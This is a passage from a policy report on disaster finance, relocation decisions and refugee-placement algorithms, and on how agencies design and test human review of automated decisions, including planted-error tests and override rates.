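The terms of the $200 million bond that replaced the old one in May 2026 give some idea of the cost. Modellers expect the bond to lose 2.48% of its value in an average year, and investors earn a risk margin of 6.75%, about 2.7 times as much. If a committee paid the 30% minimum for near misses, and near misses occurred in 2% of years, the expected loss would rise by 0.6 percentage points. If investors still earned about 2.7 times the expected loss, Jamaica would pay roughly 1.6% of the bond's value, or $3.3 million, more each year.

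The World Bank defends the bond's thresholds on the grounds that more frequent payments mean higher premiums. A looser trigger would therefore cost more. A committee that paid out in the same storms would cost more still, because investors could only guess how often it would be generous and might doubt that it would ever be strict. One buyer told Fortune that it liked the fixed trigger because it left little uncertainty after a storm.

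CVF-V20 replies that this certainty mainly benefits investors and rigid terms leave Jamaica exposed. A government can reduce that exposure without giving anyone discretion over the bond. The payout could rise gradually from zero as the pressure falls, so that one millibar would no longer make a difference of $45 million. This change alone would not have helped much after Beryl if the storm really was one millibar short, but starting small payments at a slightly higher pressure would have. A gradual scale also reduces the amount either side could lose from an honest error in measuring the pressure.

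A smoother scale would not have solved Malawi's problem, because the model assumed the wrong crop. There is a good case for letting people correct a factual input like that after the season, if the contract specifies beforehand which inputs they may correct, what evidence they need and the deadline. Reinsurers could price such a clause far more easily than an open-ended right to complain. The clause would not cover errors in settings that nobody had thought to list, such as the missing temperature.

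The money for those has to come from outside the fixed contract. Reeves points to insurance schemes for farmers that keep a separate fund to pay when an index misses a real loss. People can use judgement in paying from such a fund, much as committees do when they release emergency aid, without changing what investors owe. Jamaica already spreads its risk in a similar way, with budget reserves, emergency credit and a regional insurance pool alongside the bond. In Artemis' *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*, the risk-finance adviser Conor Meenan argued that these gave the country enough money after Beryl. The regional pool paid Jamaica for that storm, though far less than the bond might have.

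## Where human judgement enters relocation decisions

Insurance helps people rebuild where they are, but governments turn to relocation when they think protecting a place will fail or cost too much. AI has so far played little part in these decisions. Officials use flood maps, cost formulas and scoring sheets, and no government appears to use a machine-learning model to rank households or villages for relocation. Such models are mostly still research prototypes. The closest tested use is in refugee placement, where software recommends where to settle people who have already left home.

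### How American towns choose which homes to buy

In a buyout, a local government buys a flood-prone house, demolishes it and permanently keeps the land as open space. FEMA funds many American buyouts and usually pays up to 75% of the cost, but owners can't apply to FEMA directly. A town or county decides which homes to put forward, the state chooses among the applications, and FEMA checks that they qualify.

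FEMA requires a buyout to prevent at least as much damage as it costs. To avoid analysing every house, it also uses precalculated benefits, an amount based on the average benefit of past buyouts. If the homes lie in the official high-risk flood zone and their average cost is no more than that amount, FEMA accepts the project as cost-effective. The amount was $276,000 in 2013 and $323,000 in 2021. Under the 2021 amount, a town could combine a $450,000 house with two $200,000 houses, because they average about $283,000. This makes applications faster, but nobody calculates how much damage buying a particular house would prevent.

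The cost test also influences who gets an offer to leave and who gets protection. Suppose two streets have 100 homes each. Future flood damage to each home would total 120% of its value in today's money, and demolition costs $20,000 per home. A flood wall would prevent all the damage.

| | Homes worth $500,000 | Homes worth $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented | $60 million | $18 million |
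| Cost of a flood wall | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cost of buying and demolishing the homes | $52 million | $17 million |

The wall pays for itself only on the expensive street, while a buyout passes the cost-benefit test on both. An analyst would probably recommend a wall for the richer residents and a buyout for the poorer ones, although both streets face the same floods. A reviewer could check every valuation and find no mistake, as with Louisiana's rebuilding grants.

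Owners have more power over these buyouts than most people have over the other decisions in this report. Federal rules make the buyouts voluntary, and the town must tell owners in writing that it will not force a sale if they refuse. But the town decides who gets an offer, and owners can only refuse the offers it makes.

### Who has been bought out

*Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties* (Katharine Mach and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 40,000 American buyouts made between 1989 and 2017. Counties with larger populations and higher incomes were more likely to run buyouts, but within those counties the purchased homes were concentrated in areas of greater social vulnerability.

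These findings could point to either of two injustices. If a buyout is a benefit, people in poor counties are missing out, perhaps because their governments have too few staff to apply. If it is a burden, poorer neighbourhoods in rich counties are bearing too much of it. The records show who sold but not whether the sellers were glad to, so they are not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

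NPR reported in 2019 that most of the buyouts it examined were in neighbourhoods more than 85% white and non-Hispanic, compared with 62% nationally. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. American neighbourhoods are segregated, so many buyouts would be in neighbourhoods more than 85% white even if towns chose homes at random, and many early buyouts followed the 1993 floods in the largely white Midwest.

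Delay also affects who takes part. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found in 2019 that a typical buyout took more than five years from flood to completion. A family that can't afford to live elsewhere in the meantime may repair the house and stay, or sell it cheaply to another buyer. The town would record that the owner withdrew, as if by free choice.

### How Fiji assesses communities

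Fiji relocates whole villages only as a last resort. Forced Migration Review points out that identifying communities at risk can also help them stay longer, because officials can then reduce the danger. In April 2023 the government launched operating procedures for relocation. fijivillage reported at the time that 42 communities were on the relocation list and would be assessed and verified with the tools in the procedures. Being on the list therefore did not mean that a village would move.

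The pilot was Nabavatu, a village that Cyclone Yasa damaged in December 2020. Its residents waited more than two years for a government relocation procedure. Officials were working with them to find a site that suited their cultural, social and economic needs, which no hazard score would have measured.

The Fijian Government's *Planned relocation guidelines* call relocation a state-led process, while PreventionWeb's *From relocation to dignity* describes it as voluntary. Both can be true, since the state controls the money and the order of relocations, and the community decides whether to go. Communities can also start the process. Vunidogoloa, the first Fijian village to move because of the rising sea, asked the government for help years before it moved about two kilometres inland in 2014. Its people had agreed to go, but not necessarily to everything officials then decided, and the new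 houses came without kitchens.

Vunidogoloa had safe land of its own nearby. Indigenous clans own nearly 90% of Fiji's land and can't sell it, so when a village has no safe land of its own, both the village and the clan that would receive it must agree to the move. The Toda Peace Institute argues that relocation can succeed only if outsiders put people's connection to the land first and treat communities as capable agents, which requires outsiders to change their own timetables and procedures. An assessor could give that connection a numerical score, but residents would have good reason to question what the score meant.

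### A ranking that depends on its weights

Fiji's assessment does not have to produce a single score, but a government with many candidates for relocation and little money may want one. As an earlier example showed, which of two villages ranks higher can then depend on how much weight each factor gets. Suppose a ministry now adds a third factor, the feasibility of a move, to hazard and social vulnerability.

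| | Hazard | Social vulnerability | Feasibility | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Village B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

A reviewer who checks all six scores does not review the choice of weights, which decides whether A or B moves first. Correcting even a serious scoring error may not change the order. If the surveyors underrated the hazard in village B by a full point, correcting the score raises B's total under the first set of weights only to 7.3, and A still moves first. But if hazard keeps half the weight, B moves ahead once social vulnerability counts for more than about 31%.

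The weight given to feasibility is the hardest to justify. Feasibility should count, because a move that fails halfway helps nobody. But a village may score well because it owns spare land or has a chief who knows the right officials, so a large weight on feasibility can cancel out the extra weight the ministry gave to vulnerable people.

In the United States, FEMA's National Risk Index has a similar weakness. It combines expected yearly losses from 18 natural hazards with measures of social vulnerability and community resilience, and rates every county against the others. Planners can use it to set priorities. Maryland, for instance, used it to find communities with poor transport and a high risk of coastal flooding. FEMA does not use the index to pick homes for buyouts.

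In late 2025 FEMA replaced the data behind the vulnerability measure, partly to fit the administration's priorities. According to GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), an expert group had earlier found the new source unsuitable and worried that errors in it could make vulnerable communities look less vulnerable and vice versa. The change gave more than half of counties a different vulnerability value. GAO saw no evidence that FEMA had tested how this affected the overall risk scores. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, replied that it had done a sensitivity analysis and needed no further analysis because it planned no more updates. GAO accepted that FEMA's comparison of vulnerability values was valid, but said it did not show the effect on overall risk scores. A county planner who checked her own figures could have confirmed that they matched the new source without learning that the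 source was in dispute.

### What refugee placement shows about review

Switzerland has tested a tool called GeoMatch, which recommends a canton (a Swiss region) for each refugee case, usually one person or a family. For each of the 26 cantons, a model predicts how much of the next three years a refugee would spend in work. It uses facts such as age, nationality and native language, but not education or work experience, which the government's register lacks. The software recommends cantons that raise total expected employment without breaking the quotas for each canton and nationality. A placement officer can accept or override the recommendation.

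*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of such a tool, covering 2,000 cases from January 2020 to June 2023. The model recommended a canton for half of the cases, and the recommendation for the other half was drawn at random under the same quotas, which is close to what Switzerland normally does. Neither officers nor refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation.

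Refugees in the control group worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. The model's recommendations raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 0.8 months of work per person, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 4.3 points. The gain was 3.9 points for people placed in 2022 and 2023, with no detectable gain for those placed in 2020 and 2021. The researchers think the pandemic made the job market different from the one in the model's training data. This is plausible, but they did not plan the comparison between years in advance. They also developed the tool, but random assignment and official employment records leave little room for bias in the main result.

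The officers followed 96.5% of the model's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones, so their approval was no evidence that a recommendation was good. For people placed in 2020 and 2021, the figures imply that officers followed about 98% of the model's recommendations, although these brought no measurable benefit. The officers were not necessarily careless, because the files didn't show which canton would suit a particular person's job prospects, and the results took three years to arrive.

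Officers changed about 3% of cases, and their notes on these often mentioned relatives, family-reunification rules or medical needs. These overrides could hardly affect average employment, but they could matter a great deal to someone who needed a particular hospital. Like the call workers in Allegheny County, the officers were useful reviewers when they had information that the model lacked.

### Promises from past data

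Before the trial, the evidence for these tools came from backtests, which estimate how past refugees would have done if software had placed them. A 2018 backtest by many of the same researchers suggested that matching could raise employment in Switzerland from 15% to 26% in the third year. In the trial, the share of cases with an adult in work after three years rose by 5.2 percentage points, about half the gain the backtest suggested, although the two studies used different groups and measures.

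Backtests can mislead because the software picks the place with the highest prediction, which is often high partly by chance. Suppose a refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in each of ten towns, but the predictions vary by a few points. The software picks the town with a prediction of 35%, and an evaluation that relies on the same predictions shows a gain of five points that does not exist. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which no placement could change average employment. Evaluations based on the models still showed improvements, even when the models were accurate.

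Supporters can answer such worries with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the gains in the United States with several methods and got similar results, most of them statistically significant. The Swiss trial is stronger evidence that the gains are real, because it randomly assigned people to each method and compared their outcomes. A relocation ministry is unlikely to get such strong evidence, since it could hardly assign villages at random to stay or leave.

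### Letting staff change the inputs

HIAS, an American resettlement agency, began using a tool called Annie MOORE in 2017 to choose towns for refugee families. *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (2021) explains that the tool's designers deferred to the agency's staff, who can change every part of the problem the tool solves as well as the final placement.

*Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the software that shows staff how an override would affect total expected employment. When an employee drags a family to another town on the screen, the colours show the family's expected employment minus the value of the places it would take from later arrivals. Suppose a family of three can expect 1.1 jobs in one town and 0.8 in another. If each place is worth 0.3 jobs to later arrivals in the first town and 0.1 in the second,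 the scores are 0.2 and 0.5. The software recommends the second town, although the family's own job prospects are better in the first.

An employee can see that trade-off and decide whether it is fair to the family. The colours measure only jobs, however. A cousin in the first town would be a good reason to override the recommendation, but the screen would show only that doing so worsened job prospects.

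Staff may do more good by correcting a forecast that affects every placement. After the November 2016 election, HIAS expected the government to admit fewer refugees, but the official numbers did not change until March 2017. Arrivals that year reached 65% of the original capacity. In a simulation, software that relied on the original number reserved good places for people who never came, and achieved 95% of the best possible employment. Updating the number in March raised this to 97%, and staff who trusted their own expectations could have updated it months earlier. Ahani and colleagues calculated the employment percentages as if the tool's predictions were correct, and did not test how staff used the tool in practice.

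### Reasons for one person, and for everyone

Swiss officials also have to explain some individual placements. Omnilex's *asylum canton assignment annulled for hearing violation* reproduces a 2025 court ruling on an asylum seeker's assignment to a canton. If a person has asked for a particular canton, or something in the file points to one, the authorities must address this specifically in their decision and can't just issue a standard form without reasons.

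The rules behind the placements get less scrutiny. An expert report for the Swiss Parliament (2024) examined the ordinary distribution system, which is separate from GeoMatch. It found that staff could adjust the system's settings and override its proposals, but that the documentation omitted several settings that affected the results. In May 2025 the government decided that more transparency about the algorithm was unnecessary, according to EUAA's *Federal Council adopts position on Council of States report on distribution*. An asylum seeker can therefore demand reasons for her placement but cannot find out how officials set up the system that proposed it.

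Refugees have little say in where they are placed. Switzerland considers their wishes only in narrow cases, such as close family ties or health needs. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, propose a method that uses refugees' preferences as well as their predicted employment. That would be a modest form of consent, since refugees could choose among places but not decline to be placed.

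Villagers deciding whether to leave a threatened home are comparing a new site with the place they already have, whereas officials placing a refugee, who has to live somewhere in the new country, are comparing one unfamiliar place with another. The people in the Swiss trial were 28 years old on average, 84% of them were men, and most came alone. When a village relocates, elders and children move too, and residents leave behind graves and fishing grounds. Employment is also easy to count after three years, but the benefit of a relocation may not be clear until a flood 30 years later. The trial shows that software can improve a choice that somebody has to make anyway, but it offers little help in deciding whether to leave.

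### What an official can answer for when a move is final

An agency that wrongly refuses a repair grant can pay it late, but it can't give back a demolished house. Under FEMA's rules, a town normally has to remove the buildings within 90 days of buying them. Delaying a move is also risky. If a village faces a 2% chance of a deadly flood each year, its risk over a five-year wait is almost 10%.

The official who approves a move can explain what she knew and did at the time. As with a trigger, it would be unfair to judge her by whether the flood comes. She should be able to tell residents which ways of protecting the village her staff considered, how uncertain the flood estimate was, whether the new site has water and secure land rights, and why their village came before another. If she never asked about the water, she is to blame for that even if the move turns out well. Where the rules allow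 it, she can let families live at the new site for a year before anyone demolishes the old one.

An official's approval can establish that a move is lawful, affordable and probably wise, but only the residents can waive their claim to stay in their homes. If they freely agree, the government does them no wrong by demolishing the houses, which would otherwise be a serious wrong. Governments sometimes remove people without consent and may be justified, for instance when staying would endanger rescuers. The justification then has to come from the danger rather than from the official's approval.

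Consent is also a good check on the decision, because residents know what they would lose and can refuse to move. The official who handled 150 grant refusals a day lacked that knowledge and had no power to reject a decision.

People sometimes agree to move only because every alternative is worse. Their consent can still count, as it does when a patient agrees to surgery because she would otherwise die. But consent carries less weight if the party making the offer also created the bad alternative. If a council stops clearing a street's drains and then offers to buy the flooded houses, the owners' agreement does little to excuse the council.

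Relocation can also affect people who did not agree to it. A landlord can sell a house without the tenant's agreement, although the tenant may be entitled to help with moving. If 90 of 100 villagers vote to leave and the school goes with them, the other ten can stay, but in a much poorer village. In the United States, each owner decides separately, so a family that refuses a buyout may end up living among empty lots.

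Consent is weakest as a defence of the order in which people move. It lets owners refuse a move they don't want, but an owner whom the town never put forward has no offer to accept or refuse. Similarly, in the hypothetical case of the two villages, village A's agreement to go first makes it permissible to move village A, but the people of village B have not agreed to anything. The ministry still owes them a reason for the weights that put them second.

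## Designing the review and testing whether it works

The state agency whose official approved 150 repair-grant refusals a day could set up a real review instead. It would have to decide which of the tool's outputs a person reviews, what that reviewer sees, and whether she judges each case before seeing the tool's recommendation. It would also have to decide how long she has for each case, when she may override the tool, and who learns of repeated errors and can change the rule. Most of these choices take staff time, so spending more time on one leaves less for the others.

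### Which outputs go to a person

An agency can rank files by how likely they are to contain a mistake, or it can have software point to a particular mistake. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated both methods for American states that double-check food-stamp awards before paying them. A reviewer who has only a risk score must search the file for mistakes herself, whereas a flag shows her, for example, that the wages on the form don't match the payslip.

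Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes ten minutes to search one part of a file and corrects any errors there half the time. Each correction therefore takes an average of 20 minutes if every part contains an error, and longer if some don't. Checking a flag takes five minutes, so if 80% of flags are real and reviewers fix 80% of those, each correction takes about eight minutes. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags.

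These accuracy figures are assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood calls the flagging method largely unproven for food-stamp errors. Flags also miss anything that leaves no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. At the repair-grant agency, flagging could catch two flat numbers at one address, but not a flooded ground floor that nobody photographed.

A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system was probably better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful. If each review took 20 minutes, the difference would add 640 hours of work over 20,000 decisions.

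People may also want a human to make certain decisions because of what is at stake, even if the machine rarely makes mistakes. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this idea with two simulated firefighting robots. They asked firefighters which features of a fire matter most, had 54 people rate how morally sensitive various situations were, and used the ratings to build formulas that score a decision's moral sensitivity from 0 to 6. One robot handed decisions that scored above 3.5 to a person, and the other handed over only those above 5.

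One formula covers sending a firefighter in to rescue a badly injured victim. The score starts at 6.47 and falls by 0.05 for each minute left before the building collapses. It falls further if the temperature is safe or the victim is close to the source of the fire. If the building is dangerously hot, the victim is far from the source and 30 minutes remain, the score is 4.97. At that score, the cautious robot would ask a person whether to risk a firefighter's life, and the other robot would decide by itself.

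Each of the 72 participants worked with both robots and could take over any decision. The cautious robot gave participants 71% of the decisions and the more independent one gave them 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed the difference. In the ratings survey, people start to feel uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a score of about 4.2. Participants took over only 27% of the decisions at or above that score that the more independent robot kept, so letting people step in was a weak substitute for asking them.

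The cautious robot did not save more victims, but most participants rescued everyone with either robot, so the game was unlikely to show a difference. Most participants were also young graduates whom the researchers knew or had recruited at their university, and experienced firefighters might intervene more often. An aid agency could use the same method by referring to a person every refusal that would leave a family without shelter, regardless of the tool's confidence level. Someone would still have to approve that criterion, just as someone had to choose the robots' settings of 3.5 and 5.

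### The same hours spent in two ways

The figures in this example are invented. A system refuses 20,000 applicants, 2,000 of them wrongly, and the agency has 1,667 hours for review. Reviewers can spend five minutes on every refusal, or 20 minutes on each of the 5,000 refusals the system is least certain about. In five minutes, they catch 30% of the wrong refusals they review and mistakenly reverse 2% of the right ones. In 20 minutes, they catch 70% and mistakenly reverse 5%. The 5,000 uncertain cases include 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong refusals.

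| | Five minutes on all 20,000 | Twenty minutes on the 5,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that reviewers correct | 600 | 840 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 1,400 | 1,160 |
| Right refusals that reviewers mistakenly reverse | 360 | 190 |
| Total errors | 1,760 | 1,350 |

The longer review leaves fewer errors of both kinds, but only because the system's uncertainty scores are used to select files where errors are more common. If the agency picked 5,000 files at random, they would contain about 500 wrong refusals, and 1,875 errors would remain. The two plans would leave the same number of errors if the 5,000 files contained about 650 wrong refusals. An agency should therefore measure how well the uncertainty scores identify errors before using them to decide who gets a review.

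### What the other 15,000 people are owed

Under the better plan, 15,000 people get no human review, and 800 of them should have received a grant. They could object that other applicants got 20 minutes of an official's time. This objection is fairly weak, because giving everyone five minutes instead would leave 240 more people wrongly refused.

They have a stronger objection if the remaining errors are concentrated in particular groups. The system rates these refusals as high-confidence, and high-confidence mistakes often have a systematic cause, such as treating one street address as one home. The 800 could include most of the downstairs flats in a city.

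Reviewing the 15,000 as well would take another 5,000 hours. If reviewers were as accurate as they were on the uncertain cases, they would overturn 560 of the 800 wrong refusals but also 710 of the 14,200 correct ones, so errors in this group would rise from 800 to 950. The review could still be worthwhile, because refusing an entitled family is usually worse than paying one that doesn't qualify. A wrong refusal would have to be about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong payment to justify the extra mistakes, before counting the cost of staff.

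If the agency decides against this, it should at least tell these people that nobody reviewed their applications. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction in recruitment. In its example, a manager weighs up a successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The rejection had no meaningful human involvement, so the employer has to apply the UK's safeguards for automated decisions.

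The 15,000 should also be able to contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene, and should get a reason specific enough to dispute. They should not have to prove the tool wrong before a person looks at their file.

Many people won't appeal, so the agency should also review a random sample of the 15,000. A sample of 500 would take 167 hours, a tenth of the original budget. If reviewers found 27 wrong refusals, the estimated error rate for the whole group would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. The 27 files would also show whether the errors had a common cause.

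### A queue that never rejects anyone

In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system may queue people for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. AllotNet is a small model meant to learn how people in many cultures judge who should get scarce aid first. It scores households by need, and a planner then proposes aid packages that fit the budget. A person reviews the queue and can veto the proposals.

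The rule treats the two kinds of mistake differently because a family loses its aid if the system wrongly rejects it, while a reviewer loses only some time if the system wrongly queues the family for review. The rule is also easy to write into a contract and easy to check.

A family that stays at the bottom of a queue until the money runs out has in effect been refused. In a demonstration with 400,000 simulated households and a $12 million budget, AllotNet's planner proposed packages for 109,650. Of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores, only 384 got one. The planner is designed to meet as much need per dollar as it can, and larger families cost more to help. The neediest households it passed over typically needed $163 a month for basic goods, compared with $105 for those it helped.

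One family ranked 281st for need and lacked 97% of what it needed to live on, but got nothing. Another ranked 221,544th and got a package, because covering its shortfall cost only about $40. The system had followed the rule, since it had rejected nobody. Nowak acknowledges that reviewers need to know the queue does not rank people by need, and that a programme might have to add a fairness constraint.

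The rule also depends on the quality of the review. The official who blindly approves 150 recommendations a day would satisfy the rule, because she issues the refusals and the tool only recommends them. An agency that adopts the rule should therefore give reviewers the file and the authority to award aid, and promise each applicant a decision by a certain date. In the invented example, ten reviewers who each spend 35 hours a week on cases would need about 19 weeks to spend 20 minutes on each of the 20,000 people. The agency would also have to decide what happens to people still waiting after the deadline. For instance, it could pay them a small advance, but that would use money that other families need.

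Nowak trained AllotNet only on millions of simulated sessions in which invented people chose whom to help. The model recovered the preferences Nowak had built into these people, but its structure was well suited to finding them. Nowak also ran the finished need score on four real household surveys. In three of them, it agreed fairly well with a standard measure of food consumption, but that measure is one of the score's inputs. None of the surveys recorded who should have received aid. Nobody has tested the queue with reviewers, so the rule is supported only by argument.

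### What the reviewer sees

A recommendation can influence a reviewer more than the same information presented without one. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental-health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, and stayed unbiased when a biased system only flagged a feature of the case. When the system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

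The grant tool could similarly show "two applications at this street address" instead of "refuse", so that the official has a fact to check. But reviewers may also take less notice of good advice.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. "Duplicate of application 2231, same street address" meets that condition because the official can compare the two files. "Roof texture lowered the damage score by 0.12" does not, because she would have to assess the roof herself to check it. Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Who Does What?* cites research in which they led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

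In the firefighting study, Verhagen and colleagues found that participants took over more decisions when the robots listed the possible good and bad consequences of each option, but not when they listed how much each feature had contributed to the score. This suggests showing reviewers the consequences of each choice. On the grant screen, the official might see that a refusal would leave a family of five in a house without a working kitchen. That would give her a reason to examine the case more closely, but it could also lead her to approve sad cases that don't qualify.

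Gaube and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that overseers may need to see how uncertain a system is. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing the AI's confidence. Uncertainty scores may be more useful for deciding which files to review, as in the staffing example. For either use, the scores have to be well calibrated, like the forecasts behind a trigger.

Reviewers can also like a new screen that doesn't make their decisions more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a screen for checking an AI agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that asked its staff whether they preferred the new screen could have wrongly concluded that it improved their decisions.

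### Judging before the tool does

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept an answer. A common version hides the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. Another asks her to write down why the recommendation might be wrong.

The evidence on cognitive forcing is encouraging but mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.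 *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found forcing worsened automation bias.

Cognitive forcing also takes time. If a first judgement adds eight minutes to a 20-minute review, 1,667 hours will cover about 3,570 files instead of 5,000. The extra time seems worthwhile for difficult refusals, but not for checking whether two flat numbers match. The first judgements also give the agency a record of what its officials would have decided without the tool, which it needs anyway to judge whether the tool helps.

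Training people to recognise their own biases is cheaper, but the results are just as mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental-health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases. In another study, training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their mistakes. Neither study involved AI. Practising on old cases, with prompt feedback on the right answer, may help aid officials more, because they rarely learn in their ordinary work when a refusal was wrong.

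### How long a review takes

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge.

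The time a review needs depends on what the reviewer has to check. Chohlas-Wood reports that in one state, experienced food-stamp staff took under five minutes to check a household's income, but about seven and a half when they also checked other parts of the file. An agency can time a few good reviewers on its own cases and use the results to set the quota, which should allow time for phone calls to applicants. At 20 minutes a file, a reviewer can review at most 22 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

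### Who may override, and who can change the rule

A reviewer needs to be able to act on what she finds. If approving a refusal takes one click and overriding it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, a tired reviewer will approve doubtful refusals. The agency can make the effort more equal by asking for a short reason for either decision.

A reviewer shouldn't be able to favour a relative unnoticed. ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log every override with the reasons for it, and to have a way to re-review or reverse decisions if a reviewer goes wrong. It also recommends that reviewers be independent and able to influence senior managers. A sensible arrangement would let one official change a refusal to a grant but require two to change a grant to a refusal. A second official could check a sample of overrides for favouritism.

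Correcting one refusal doesn't help the next family with the same problem. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a compliance layer to the real-time and systemic oversight they describe, with officers who can enforce legal or contractual duties. Suppose reviewers override 60 refusals in a month and write "two homes, one address" each time. Somebody has to read the log, see the pattern and get the software firm to change how the tool matches addresses. If the firm delays, a compliance officer should be able to stop the tool from refusing applications as duplicates. After the repair, the agency also has to rerun the applications it refused earlier, because those families won't know that anything has changed.

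The regulator also advises organisations to set acceptable error rates in advance, report test results to senior management and consider a manual fallback. A fallback is realistic only if the agency still has enough staff who can assess claims without the tool.

### Testing with planted errors

A review can fail in practice even if its written design seems sound. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The most direct test is to put recommendations the agency knows are wrong into reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they correct.

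To test reviewers, the agency can take closed cases that inspectors have verified on the ground, reverse the recommendation in some of them and mix them with new files. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which files are tests, and no test decision should reach a real family. The agency should plant few errors, because reviewers who find one in every third file will probably become more suspicious than usual. Some errors should be visible in the file, while others should be detectable only by phoning somebody.

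*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who were checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI was wrong, so a test has to record what reviewers finally decide as well as what they notice.

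At these rates, false alarms can outnumber the errors reviewers catch when most refusals are correct. If reviewers checked all 20,000 refusals in the staffing example and reversed every one they doubted, they would correct 880 wrong refusals but also overturn 1,800 right ones, raising total errors from 2,000 to 2,920. The test therefore needs to include plenty of correct recommendations alongside the planted errors.

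The test also needs enough planted errors. With 100, a catch rate of 44% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, and with 25 it could be off by nearly 20. The agency should calculate separate rates for groups such as renters, owners and people who applied in another language. An overall rate of 45% could mean that reviewers catch 70% of the errors against one group and 20% of those against another. Even with 100 planted errors in each of two groups, chance alone could produce a gap of more than ten points.

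Another part of the test compares officials working alone, the tool working alone and the two together on the same kinds of cases. Suppose that on 300 cases with known answers, officials alone make 36 mistakes, the tool alone makes 30, and officials with the tool make 24. The combination is better than either alone, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy and treat as the most demanding standard of effective oversight. If officials with the tool make 33 mistakes instead, the tool helps the officials, but their review makes the tool's decisions worse. The agency might still keep the review so that somebody can answer to the families, but it couldn't claim that the review prevents errors.

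The same method works for testing rule approval. Before a committee adopts a scoring sheet, somebody can give the members a version with a known flaw, such as one that marks down any project in a large city. If none of them notices the flaw, the committee's approval of the real sheet deserves little confidence.

### Checking against what happened on the ground

Planted errors show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, the agency has to visit homes after the decisions. American food-stamp audits offer a model. According to Chohlas-Wood, state officials draw a random sample of households each month, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information.

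A sample that contains only households receiving benefits can't be used to find people whom the state wrongly turned away. A disaster agency should therefore include refused applicants in its sample, and also visit some streets where nobody applied. Inspectors should go before the owners repair the damage, and shouldn't know what the tool or the reviewer decided. For a relocation ranking, inspectors can check the condition of houses or a new site's water supply within months, but the flood forecast may take decades to test.

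### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

The override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are correcting errors, though managers often look at it because it is easy to collect. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 50, a rate of 5%. If the first office overrides only wrong refusals, 50 errors remain. If the second picks at random, it corrects about five wrong refusals and reverses 45 right ones, leaving 140 errors.

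A low override rate is not very informative, since the Swiss placement officers overrode random recommendations about as rarely as the model's. A high rate might mean that reviewers are alert, prejudiced or annoyed with the software. A target would make the rate even less informative, since staff who had to override 5% of cases could choose them arbitrarily.

Override rates can help an agency decide whose decisions to examine. If the agency assigns files at random and one official overrides none of 400 while her colleagues override 5%, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. But she may be the only one who is right about when to override, so someone has to check the files.

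### Signs of a failing review, and who answers for what

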